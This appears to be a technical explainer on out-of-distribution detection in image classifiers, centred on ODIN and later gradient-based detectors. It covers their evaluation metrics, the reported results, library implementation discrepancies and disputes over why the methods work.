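# ODIN and gradient-based out-of-distribution detection: how the methods work and why their success is disputed

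## Out-of-distribution detection and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). The usual setting is image classification. A network trained to sort photographs into ten classes will put any picture into one of them, even a chest X-ray or a page of handwriting. A detector flags such pictures so that a person or another system can deal with them.

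*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that flattens the classifier's output probabilities and uses a gradient to shift each image slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence. Many later detectors use gradients in other ways, and researchers disagree about why any of them work.

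*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) compares OOD detection with three older, related problems. In anomaly detection, the training data may contain a few abnormal examples. Novelty detection starts from a single class of normal data. Open-set recognition trains on some classes of a dataset and treats the remaining classes as unknowns. Work on OOD detection typically takes its unknowns from a different dataset, which can differ from the training data in many ways besides its classes.

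### Why classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

Here f_i(x) is the logit of class i for the input x, the sum runs over all classes, and T is the temperature, which equals 1 during training. Suppose a three-class network produces logits of 4, 2 and 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. At T = 10 they are 39.1%, 32.0% and 28.9%, and as T grows further all three approach one third. Temperature never changes which class has the highest probability for a given image, but it matters for detection because it can change which of two images has the higher top probability.

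The softmax formula cannot assign probability to "none of these", because the probabilities always sum to one over the known classes. They depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 12 and 11 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1.

Training does not make up for what the formula lacks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. The network has no reason to learn what sets dogs apart. A dog looks like neither vehicle, but if it happens to have some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network may label it a truck with high confidence.

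Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential in the softmax makes the problem worse. In the example above, raising the top logit from 4 to 5 raises its probability from 84.4% to 93.6%. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

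Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had attributed similar behaviour to linearity. A linear model's output grows with distance from the training data, so its most extreme predictions occur in regions without training data. They gave 10,000 noise images to a network trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit a probability above 50%. The network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near fixed centres, made no such errors.

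In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network highly confident in one class. A network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero) divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Almost any input, scaled up far enough, enters a region that it does not leave with further scaling. There the logits grow at constant rates, and one grows faster than the others, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature does not change the limit. Hein and colleagues add that the theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded, so it explains a tendency but does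 not predict the network's confidence on a given photograph.

### A score, a threshold and the softmax baseline

A detector consists of a scoring function and a threshold. It computes a number S(x) for each input, accepts the input as ID if the number exceeds the threshold, and rejects it as OOD otherwise. A post-hoc detector computes its score from an already trained classifier without changing the weights. The classifier's labels for accepted images stay the same, since the network can still classify the original image as usual.

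Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, propose a formal definition of OOD in which the ID distribution must place almost no probability where the OOD distribution places most of its probability. A picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals, but a blurry picture of a dog is not, under their usage, because "dog" is still the correct answer. They call a change of class a semantic shift, and a change of appearance that leaves the class unchanged a covariate shift.

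Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at T = 1. Softmax probabilities tend to be too high on unfamiliar inputs, but they reasoned that a detector needs only the order of the scores. If familiar images average 99% and noise averages 91%, a threshold between them still separates most of the two groups, even though both figures are poor estimates of the chance of being right.

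Li and colleagues object to treating a low top probability as a sign that an input is out-of-distribution. A low top probability means that the network is uncertain between known labels, which they argue is a different matter. An ambiguous ID image gets a low score, and an out-of-distribution image that has one class's features gets a high one. Better scoring does not remove either kind of error. They nevertheless describe MSP as still highly competitive, which makes it a strong baseline for gradient-based methods.

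### FPR95 and AUROC

Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are in-distribution, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate, so researchers mostly report two other numbers.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

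Consider two invented detectors, each scoring the same 100 ID and 100 OOD images:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID scores | 90 in the range 0.90–0.99, 10 in the range 0.30–0.39 | 100 in the range 0.60–0.69 |
| OOD scores | 60 in the range 0.50–0.59, 40 in the range 0.10–0.19 | 20 in the range 0.80–0.89, 80 in the range 0.10–0.19 |
| FPR95 | 60% | 20% |
| AUROC | 94% | 80% |

Detector A must lower its threshold into the 0.30s to accept 95 ID images, which also lets in 60 OOD images. Detector B can keep its threshold in the 0.60s and lets in 20. AUROC is the share of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. With detector A, 90 ID images score higher than all 100 OOD images and the other ten score higher than 40 each, which makes 9,000 + 400 = 9,400 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.94. With detector B, every ID image scores higher than 80 OOD images, which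 makes 8,000 pairs, or 0.80. Detector B is therefore better on FPR95 and detector A on AUROC, because detector A's ten low-scoring ID images reduce its pair count only slightly but determine its threshold.

FPR95 and AUROC can rank the same detectors differently in real comparisons. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, tested detectors on a network trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with nature photographs from iNaturalist as the out-of-distribution data. MSP had the better FPR95, 63.69% against 64.91% for the energy score, which combines all the logits, but the energy score had the better AUROC, 88.48% against 87.59%.

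Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, which can confuse readers who compare them. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, and the definition of FPR95 above follows them. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes what FPR95 measures. Under the second convention, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The invented detectors then score 10% for A and 100% for B, which reverses their ranking.

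In the first tests of MSP, the MNIST network assigned Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, but MSP still separated the noise from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 90%. Typeface letters were harder to tell from the digits, with an AUROC of 85%. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, MSP reached 95% against pictures of scenes.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

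Judging by the last of those figures, a detector's score depends heavily on the choice of OOD images. Researchers therefore split test sets into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD sets, which resemble it only loosely. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a shared benchmark for detectors, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ clearly in style or domain.

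For a CIFAR-10 network, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because both, like CIFAR-10, show particular objects. The far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to divide its test sets by content, so they sorted those sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Far" therefore has a slightly different meaning for ImageNet, where far-OOD sets are easy for detectors partly by definition.

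A detector can fail almost completely on near-OOD images. Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplane, cat and truck images in CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. The network's internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. A detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the known classes reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

### Two kinds of gradient, and the fast gradient sign step

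A gradient measures how fast an output changes as each of a set of numbers varies. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) group gradient-based detectors by whether those numbers are the image's pixels or the network's parameters. An input gradient is the derivative with respect to the pixels. For a 32 by 32 colour image it has 3,072 entries, and it gives a direction in which to alter the image, which is how ODIN uses it. A weight gradient is the derivative with respect to the parameters, and it shows how training on this one image would change the network. Detectors such as GradNorm (Huang and colleagues) use the size of this gradient as their score.

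A weight gradient also requires a loss, and a loss requires a target label, which a new image does not have. Detectors therefore have to supply a substitute, and the choice of substitute matters a great deal. Some use the class the network predicts, and others use a uniform distribution over all classes.

ODIN's use of the input gradient comes from research on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference and yet misclassified by the network. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a one-step recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method:

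x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, θ is the network's parameters and y is the true label. For a classifier, the loss is normally minus the logarithm of the probability of y, so a step that raises the loss lowers the network's confidence in the true label. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

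These small steps have a large effect because their contributions add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step changes the output by ε·m·n. With 3,072 pixel values, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each pixel contributes 0.0005 on average, but the total is about 1.5, enough to overturn a close decision between two logits. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions tend to cancel. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a simple softmax classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

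Liang and colleagues kept the sign step but reversed its purpose. ODIN changes the image to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts, so it does not need a true label. They reported that the step can have a stronger effect on ID images than on OOD images, which moves the two groups of scores further apart.

### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether the gradient carries information of its own. Huang and colleagues present it as a largely unexplored source of evidence, while Igoe and colleagues deny that it is necessary. Igoe and colleagues compared a range of weight-gradient scores with two scores computed from the output probabilities alone, using six pairings of small image datasets. The two gradient-free scores had the highest average AUROC.

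Researchers also disagree about whether gradients are larger for ID or OOD inputs. Igoe and colleagues point out that Lee and AlRegib expected an unfamiliar image to require a larger change in the network, while GradNorm relies on gradients being larger for familiar images. Huang and colleagues, who introduced GradNorm, found that gradients were larger for ID images when the target was uniform, but smaller when the target was the predicted class. There is a similar conflict over input gradients. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) step in the direction that lowers confidence, arguing that OOD scores fall further than ID scores. For a very small step, a score rises in one direction by as much as it falls in the other, so this claim and ODIN's can both hold only if something else differs, such as the temperature,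 the step length or the network.

It remains unclear how much of ODIN's reported gain comes from the test setup. Liang and colleagues chose its temperature and step size separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 images held out from that dataset. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN among the methods whose settings were chosen using test samples, and warn that such tuning gives overoptimistic results. Chen and colleagues report that ODIN does worse than plain MSP on various tasks in the OpenOOD benchmark. They attribute this to the upward step, which they say raises false confidence on near-OOD images but has little effect on ID images because their scores are already near the maximum.

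## How ODIN works and what its first tests showed

ODIN scores an image by its largest class probability, as MSP does, but first divides the logits by a temperature T and moves every pixel value by a small amount ε, the perturbation magnitude. With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN is identical to MSP.

### The procedure

Liang and colleagues process an image x as follows:

1. The classifier runs on the image once (a forward pass) and produces a logit f_i(x) for each class. The largest logit determines the predicted class, ŷ.
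2. ODIN divides all the logits by T and applies the softmax, which gives S_ŷ(x; T), the probability of the predicted class at that temperature.
3. A backward pass through the network computes ∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T), the gradient of the logarithm of that probability with respect to the pixels.
4. ODIN keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign. The result is a slightly altered image, x̃.
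5. The classifier runs on x̃ (a second forward pass). ODIN again divides the logits by T and takes the largest softmax probability, S(x̃; T), as the score.
6. If the score exceeds a threshold δ, ODIN accepts the original image as ID. Otherwise it rejects the image as OOD.

The paper's formula for the altered image is

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T))

The two minus signs cancel, so each pixel value moves in the direction that raises the score. The formula is written this way because −log S_ŷ is the ordinary training loss with the predicted class in place of the true label, and ODIN changes the input slightly to reduce this loss.

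The step is far too small to see. A typical value of ε in the paper is 0.0014, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour, so the step is about a third of the distance between neighbouring levels. Saving the altered image in such a file would round the change away.

Liang and colleagues mostly use a temperature of T = 1000, which pushes every probability close to one divided by the number of classes. In a ten-class network whose top logit exceeds each of the others by 10, the top probability at T = 1000 is about 0.101, barely above the 0.1 of a blind guess. ODIN's score is therefore useful only for ranking images, and a threshold set for one temperature or number of classes does not work for another.

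### Why raising every score can help

ODIN always steps towards higher confidence, so it raises the scores of unfamiliar images too. The step moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score. If ε is small, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is the 1-norm of the gradient, called the gradient norm below. It is never negative, so the step can separate ID from OOD images only if ID images tend to have larger gradient norms. Liang and colleagues report that they do for most of the datasets they tested.

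An invented example with three classes shows the arithmetic. Input A is an ID image whose top logit exceeds the other two by 3.8 and 9.0, as might happen with a dog that looks a little like a cat and nothing like a truck. Input B is an OOD image whose top logit exceeds both others by 4.488.

| | Input A (ID) | Input B (OOD) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps between the top logit and the others | 3.8 and 9.0 | 4.488 and 4.488 | |
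| Average gap | 6.4 | 4.488 | 1.912 |
| Score at T = 1 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.000 |
| Score at T = 1000 | 0.33476 | 0.33433 | 0.00043 |
| Gradient norm at T = 1000 | 0.6 | 0.27 | |
| Score at T = 1000 after a step of ε = 0.0014 | 0.33504 | 0.33446 | 0.00058 |

At T = 1, input A's score is 1/(1 + e^−3.8 + e^−9.0). The gap of 3.8 adds 0.022 to the denominator, while the gap of 9.0 adds only 0.0001, so how little A resembles a truck barely affects the score. Input B's two gaps add 0.011 each, for the same total, so MSP does not separate the two inputs. At T = 1000, the gaps are divided by 1000, and the exponential is nearly a straight line over such small numbers. Both gaps then count almost equally, and A scores higher because its average gap, the mean logit margin, is larger.

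The perturbation then widens this difference. It raises the logarithm of A's score by 0.0014 × 0.6 = 0.00084 and that of B's score by 0.0014 × 0.27 = 0.00038, so the difference between the scores grows from about 0.0004 to 0.0006. These numbers are small only because the high temperature compresses the scale. In logits, the perturbation raises A's average gap from 6.4 to about 7.7 and B's from 4.5 to about 5.1.

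Since both scores rise, the threshold has to rise too. A threshold of 0.3344 would reject B before the step and accept it afterwards. If A and B had equal gradient norms, the step would leave the difference between their scores almost unchanged. If the norms were swapped, with 0.27 for A and 0.6 for B, the difference would shrink from 0.00043 to 0.00027.

A high temperature does not always help either. Suppose an ID image has two gaps of 6 and an OOD image has gaps of 3 and 10. At T = 1, the ID image correctly scores higher, at 0.995 against 0.953. At T = 1000, the OOD image scores slightly higher because its average gap is 6.5, compared with 6 for the ID image. Whether either change improves detection therefore depends on the logits and gradients that real networks produce.

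### What a score costs to compute

MSP needs only the forward pass that the classifier already runs to label the image. ODIN adds a backward pass and a second forward pass. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses*, a 2022 thesis, argues that ODIN must be at least three times slower than normal classification because a backward pass typically takes longer than a forward pass.

Measurements match or exceed that estimate. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) timed detectors on a DenseNet, one image at a time. ODIN took 3.05 times as long as MSP, did 3.2 times the arithmetic and used twice the memory. The energy score, which needs no gradient, took only 5% longer than MSP. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that methods that alter the input as ODIN does were about ten times slower than the baseline on an ordinary processor and about four times slower on a graphics card.

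Both works introduce competing detectors, which is a reason to emphasize ODIN's computation and memory use. Still, the number of passes makes about a threefold increase in computation hard to avoid. The backward pass takes extra memory because it needs the intermediate results of every layer. Some deployed software can only run a trained network forwards, so it cannot compute ODIN's perturbation.

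### The design of the 2017 experiments

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of image classifier. One was a 100-layer DenseNet, in which layers receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The other was a 28-layer Wide ResNet, with layers ten times wider than a standard ResNet's. They trained each kind separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contains similar small colour photographs in 100 classes. The DenseNet misclassified 4.81% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 22.37% of the CIFAR-100 test images. The Wide ResNet misclassified 3.71% and 19.86%.

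CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so the researchers had to reduce larger photographs from other collections to that size. They made two OOD sets of 10,000 images each from Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. For one set they cut a random 32 by 32 patch out of each photograph, and for the other they scaled the whole photograph down. They did the same with LSUN, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene. A fifth set contained 8,925 scaled-down scenes from iSUN.

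The last two sets were synthetic noise. For uniform noise, the researchers drew every colour value at random between 0 and 1. For Gaussian noise, they drew values around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 and clipped them to the range 0 to 1. That spread puts about 62% of the values at exactly 0 or 1, so these images look nothing like photographs.

For each pairing of a network with an OOD set, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on held-out images. The options included T = 1 with ε = 0, which is plain MSP, so ODIN could lose to that baseline only if a combination that did at least as well on the held-out images did worse on the rest.

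### Large gains on images from other datasets

When a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 was tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet, MSP accepted 34.7% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold and ODIN accepted 4.3%. This is the result given in the abstract, and ODIN also had a lower FPR95 than MSP in every other pairing. Each cell of the table gives the FPR95 of MSP, then that of ODIN, in per cent.

| OOD set | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
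|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 88.3 → 0.5 | 98.2 → 0.1 |
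| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

How much ODIN improves on MSP depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, MSP did about equally well with both networks, accepting on average 37% of the photographs in the five natural sets with the DenseNet and 39% with the Wide ResNet. ODIN lowered the average to 6% with the DenseNet, which produced the headline figure, but only to 22% with the Wide ResNet, even though the Wide ResNet is the better classifier.

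FPR95 also improved more than AUROC. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against resized Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 25.5%, while AUROC rose from 91.0% to 92.1%. A third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve with ID images as the positive class, dropped slightly, from 89.7% to 89.0%. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues chose T and ε to minimise FPR95, which tuned the detector for a single threshold rather than the whole ranking.

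The most dramatic results, those on noise images, make the baseline look worse than it was. With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, MSP accepted 95.4% of the Gaussian noise images at the 95% threshold, but its AUROC was still 81.8%. As with the invented detector A, a few low-scoring ID images set the threshold, and nearly all the noise images scored above them. ODIN removed almost all of this overlap and raised the AUROC to 99.6%.

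Liang and colleagues also looked at which ID images ODIN tends to reject, with the threshold set to accept 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The DenseNet classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images correctly, but only about 82% of the rejected ones. ODIN thus tends to give low scores to ID images that are hard to classify, the same weakness that Li and colleagues criticise in MSP.

### Small gains on similar images

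All the OOD sets in the table differ from CIFAR in more than their classes. They come from other collections, and the researchers had to crop or shrink the photographs. ODIN improved detection far less in the appendices' tests, where the in-distribution and OOD data were much more alike.

Liang and colleagues tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. ODIN lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2% and raised AUROC from 89.0% to 89.8%. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. They suggest that the CIFAR-100 network does worse because it is the less accurate classifier. Lower accuracy may explain its high error rate, but it cannot explain why ODIN helped so little, because ODIN cut the same network's FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet from 67.8% to 17.3%.

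The most informative test drew both the training data and the OOD set from one dataset, so the classes were the only systematic difference between them. Liang and colleagues split the classes of CIFAR-100 at random, training networks on 80 of them (CIFAR-80) and using the other 20 (CIFAR-20) as the OOD set. ODIN lowered FPR95 only slightly, from 84.1% to 81.1% on the DenseNet and from 80.4% to 78.3% on the Wide ResNet.

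The same DenseNet also faced resized Tiny ImageNet, which makes for a revealing comparison:

| OOD set for the CIFAR-80 DenseNet | FPR95, MSP → ODIN | AUROC, MSP → ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 84.4% → 46.3% | 76.8% → 91.7% |

The two sets were almost equally hard for MSP, but ODIN greatly improved detection on only one of them. ODIN's gain must therefore depend on something other than how hard the images are for MSP. ODIN may be detecting differences between the collections, such as the effects of resizing, more than unfamiliar classes. This comparison can't settle the question, because the classes in Tiny ImageNet may also differ more from those in CIFAR-80 than the other set's classes do.

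The settings for CIFAR-20 support the same conclusion. For the DenseNet, the search yielded T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which is equivalent to MSP with a very small perturbation. The high temperature that worked so well for detecting photographs from other datasets did not help here.

Liang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the similarity between the image sets. They measured the distance between the sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two samples that is zero when the samples come from the same distribution. The distance from CIFAR-80 was 0.057 for CIFAR-20, 0.095 for resized Tiny ImageNet and 0.4 for cropped Tiny ImageNet. ODIN tended to perform worse when the distance was smaller. In one example, the DenseNet produced nearly the same logits for a red pepper from CIFAR-20 as for an apple, a class in its training data. Temperature scaling can do little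 to separate the scores of two images with nearly the same logits.

These closer pairings are now called near-OOD tests. They were a small part of the 2017 evaluation, and the abstract does not mention them. On CIFAR-20, ODIN removed about one in 28 of the baseline's false acceptances, compared with the almost nine in ten that a reader would expect from the abstract alone.

### Whether ε applies to pixels or to normalised values

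The formula for x̃ does not specify the units of ε. Most image classifiers take normalised pixel values, which are computed by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. For CIFAR images the standard deviation is about 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so a step in normalised values is only about a quarter as large in pixel values.

The code Liang released with *ODIN* expresses ε in pixel values. It computes the gradient on the normalised image, then divides the sign of each gradient entry by the channel's standard deviation (for example, 63.0/255 for red). An implementation that uses the formula with ε = 0.0014 but omits this division takes a step about four times too small.

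An implementation can also make the step too large. In the public OOD detection library pytorch-ood, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin* sets ε to 0.05 by default and makes the correction only if the user supplies the standard deviations. Without the correction, this default changes the pixel values of a CIFAR image by about 0.012, which is about nine times the paper's typical step and three times the largest that Liang and colleagues tried. With the correction, the step is 36 times the typical one. Liang and colleagues warn that a very large ε makes detection worse, probably because the gradient no longer predicts how the score will change.

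### Which loss the program differentiates

A less visible difference concerns the gradient itself. Writing out the logarithm of the softmax score and differentiating it gives

∇_x log S_ŷ(x; T) = (1/T) · [∇_x f_ŷ(x) − Σ_j S_j(x; T) ∇_x f_j(x)]

The first term in the brackets is the gradient of the top logit. The second is an average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. ODIN's step therefore raises the top logit relative to the others. At T = 1 the few most likely classes get most of the weight, but at T = 1000 all classes get almost equal weight. The temperature can therefore change the direction of the step as well as the final score.

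The *ODIN* program computes this gradient with the cross-entropy loss, which includes the logarithm of the softmax. By default, pytorch-ood instead uses the negative log-likelihood loss from the deep learning library PyTorch. According to PyTorch's documentation page *NLLLoss*, this function should receive log-probabilities and returns minus the entry for the target class. But pytorch-ood gives it the raw logits divided by T, so the result is −f_ŷ(x)/T and the second term of the gradient disappears. The default setting therefore differentiates the top logit instead of the log softmax score.

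The two gradients can have opposite signs. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the top logit of a three-class network at a rate of 2 and both of the other logits at a rate of 3. At T = 1000, ODIN subtracts the average rate, about 2.67, from 2. The result is negative, so ODIN darkens the pixel. The default in pytorch-ood uses only the top logit's rate, so it brightens the pixel, which raises the top logit but shrinks the gap between it and the others.

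The missing term also means that the temperature has no effect on the step, because dividing a gradient by T does not change its signs. The final softmax score in pytorch-ood leaves out T as well. With the default loss, changing the temperature from 1 to 1000 therefore gives the same scores, apart from rounding. Using cross-entropy as the loss corrects the direction of the step, but the final score is still computed with T = 1.

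A second library, detectors, also applies the negative log-likelihood loss to raw logits, but it keeps T in the final score. Its default ε is zero, so it applies only temperature scaling unless the user changes that setting.

| | *ODIN* program | pytorch-ood | detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity the step raises | Log softmax score | Top logit, by default | Top logit |
| Correction for normalisation | Yes | Only if the user supplies the standard deviations | No |
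| Default ε | Depends on the network and OOD set | 0.05 | 0 |
| T in the final score | Yes | No | Yes |

It is hard to tell from existing results how much these choices matter in practice. pytorch-ood's *ODIN* reports a rerun of the CIFAR-10 tests with a Wide ResNet, ε = 0.002 and the correction for normalisation. Against cropped Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 17.2% with MSP to 14.2% with ODIN, and AUROC rose from 94.6% to 96.8%. On each of the four sets of photographs, FPR95 fell by between 2.8 and 3.7 points, compared with between 13 and 20 points for the Wide ResNet in the 2017 paper.

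The library's version of the method may be weaker, but the rerun also used a different trained network. The library's scores are higher for unfamiliar images, so its FPR95 may be computed with OOD images as the positive class. If so, the two sets of FPR95 figures can't be compared. A fair test would run both versions on the same network with the same ε.

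## The gradient-based detectors that followed

ODIN uses a gradient only to alter the image, and its final score is still a softmax probability. Some later researchers kept the pixel step but replaced the softmax score. Others computed a score from the gradient itself, taken with respect to the network's weights or its features (the values it computes from an image before the logits).

The reasons given for these detectors' designs also differed widely. *VOICE* (2024), a paper on the uncertainty of visual explanations, lists neurobiological, behavioural and reasoning-based theories of why gradients are useful, then adopts a different theory, that gradients encode the uncertainty of a loss function.

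### Moving an image towards a class

Kimin Lee, Kibok Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the softmax score with a distance. They run the training images through the classifier and compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image x to class c is

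d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

where φ(x) is the image's feature vector. Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, a deviation counts for less in a direction in which the training images themselves vary a lot. The detector then works as follows:

1. It finds the class ĉ with the smallest distance to the image.
2. It moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that reduces this distance: x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇_x d_ĉ(x)).
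3. It runs x̂ through the network and takes minus the distance to the closest class as the score.
4. It repeats these steps for other layers and adds up the scores, using weights from a logistic regression.

The second step perturbs the image as ODIN does, but to increase its closeness to a class instead of the softmax probability. Salehi and colleagues write the formula with a plus sign and call the quantity a distance, so following their formula would move the image away from the class. Their version matches the original only if the quantity is the negative of the distance.

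The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. If all classes share one covariance matrix, the resulting class probabilities have the same form as a softmax. Assigning each image to the closest class was about as accurate as using the softmax, or more accurate, which Salehi and colleagues see as support for the assumption.

The Mahalanobis distance reflects information that is lost in the softmax. Suppose a network has two features and two equally common classes, whose averages are (0, 0) and (4, 0) and whose covariance is the identity matrix. An image with features (0, 1) has squared distances of 1 and 17 from the two averages, and one with features (0, 10) has squared distances of 100 and 116. The class probabilities depend only on the difference between the two squared distances, which is 16 for both images. Both therefore have a 99.97% probability of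 belonging to the first class, although their Mahalanobis scores are −1 and −100.

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reprints some of the original results. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 13.4% of resized Tiny ImageNet images at the 95% threshold, while ODIN accepted 57.4%. For images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, the rates were 17.5% and 29.4%. Kimin Lee and colleagues tuned ε and the layer weights on each OOD dataset separately, as Liang and colleagues had tuned ODIN.

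The detector did much worse on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues tuned it with adversarial images instead of OOD images and measured an average FPR95 of 81.69%, worse than the 76.96% for MSP. They suspect that Gaussian distributions are harder to fit with 1,000 classes.

None of these results shows what the perturbation contributes, because the detector also uses a new score and combines several layers. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* includes a separate version with the perturbation, so users can compare the detector with and without it. The perturbation also adds computation, because the original algorithm computes a new one for every layer, and each requires a backward pass and another forward pass. *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports that the detector took 3.15 times as long as MSP, about the same as ODIN, which would fit a version that perturbs the image only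 once.

### Choosing the step without OOD images

To tune ODIN without OOD images, Hsu and colleagues replaced the temperature with a quantity that the network learns and chose ε from ID images alone.

The first change starts from a reading of the softmax probability as conditional on the input being ID. Writing d_in for "the input is in-distribution", the rule of conditional probability gives

p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x)

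Suppose an unfamiliar image has a probability of 0.1 of being ID and a probability of 0.09 of being both ID and a cat. An ordinary classifier outputs only the second probability divided by the first, which is 0.9, a confident prediction of "cat" for an image that is probably not ID. The second probability would be a better detection score, but the classifier doesn't output it.

Hsu and colleagues therefore build a ratio into the last layer of the network, defining each logit as f_i(x) = h_i(x)/g(x). Here g turns the image's features into a number between 0 and 1. In DeConf-C, the version they found most robust, h_i is the cosine similarity between the feature vector and a learned vector for class i. They train the network with the usual loss, then use the largest h_i as the score, without dividing by g.

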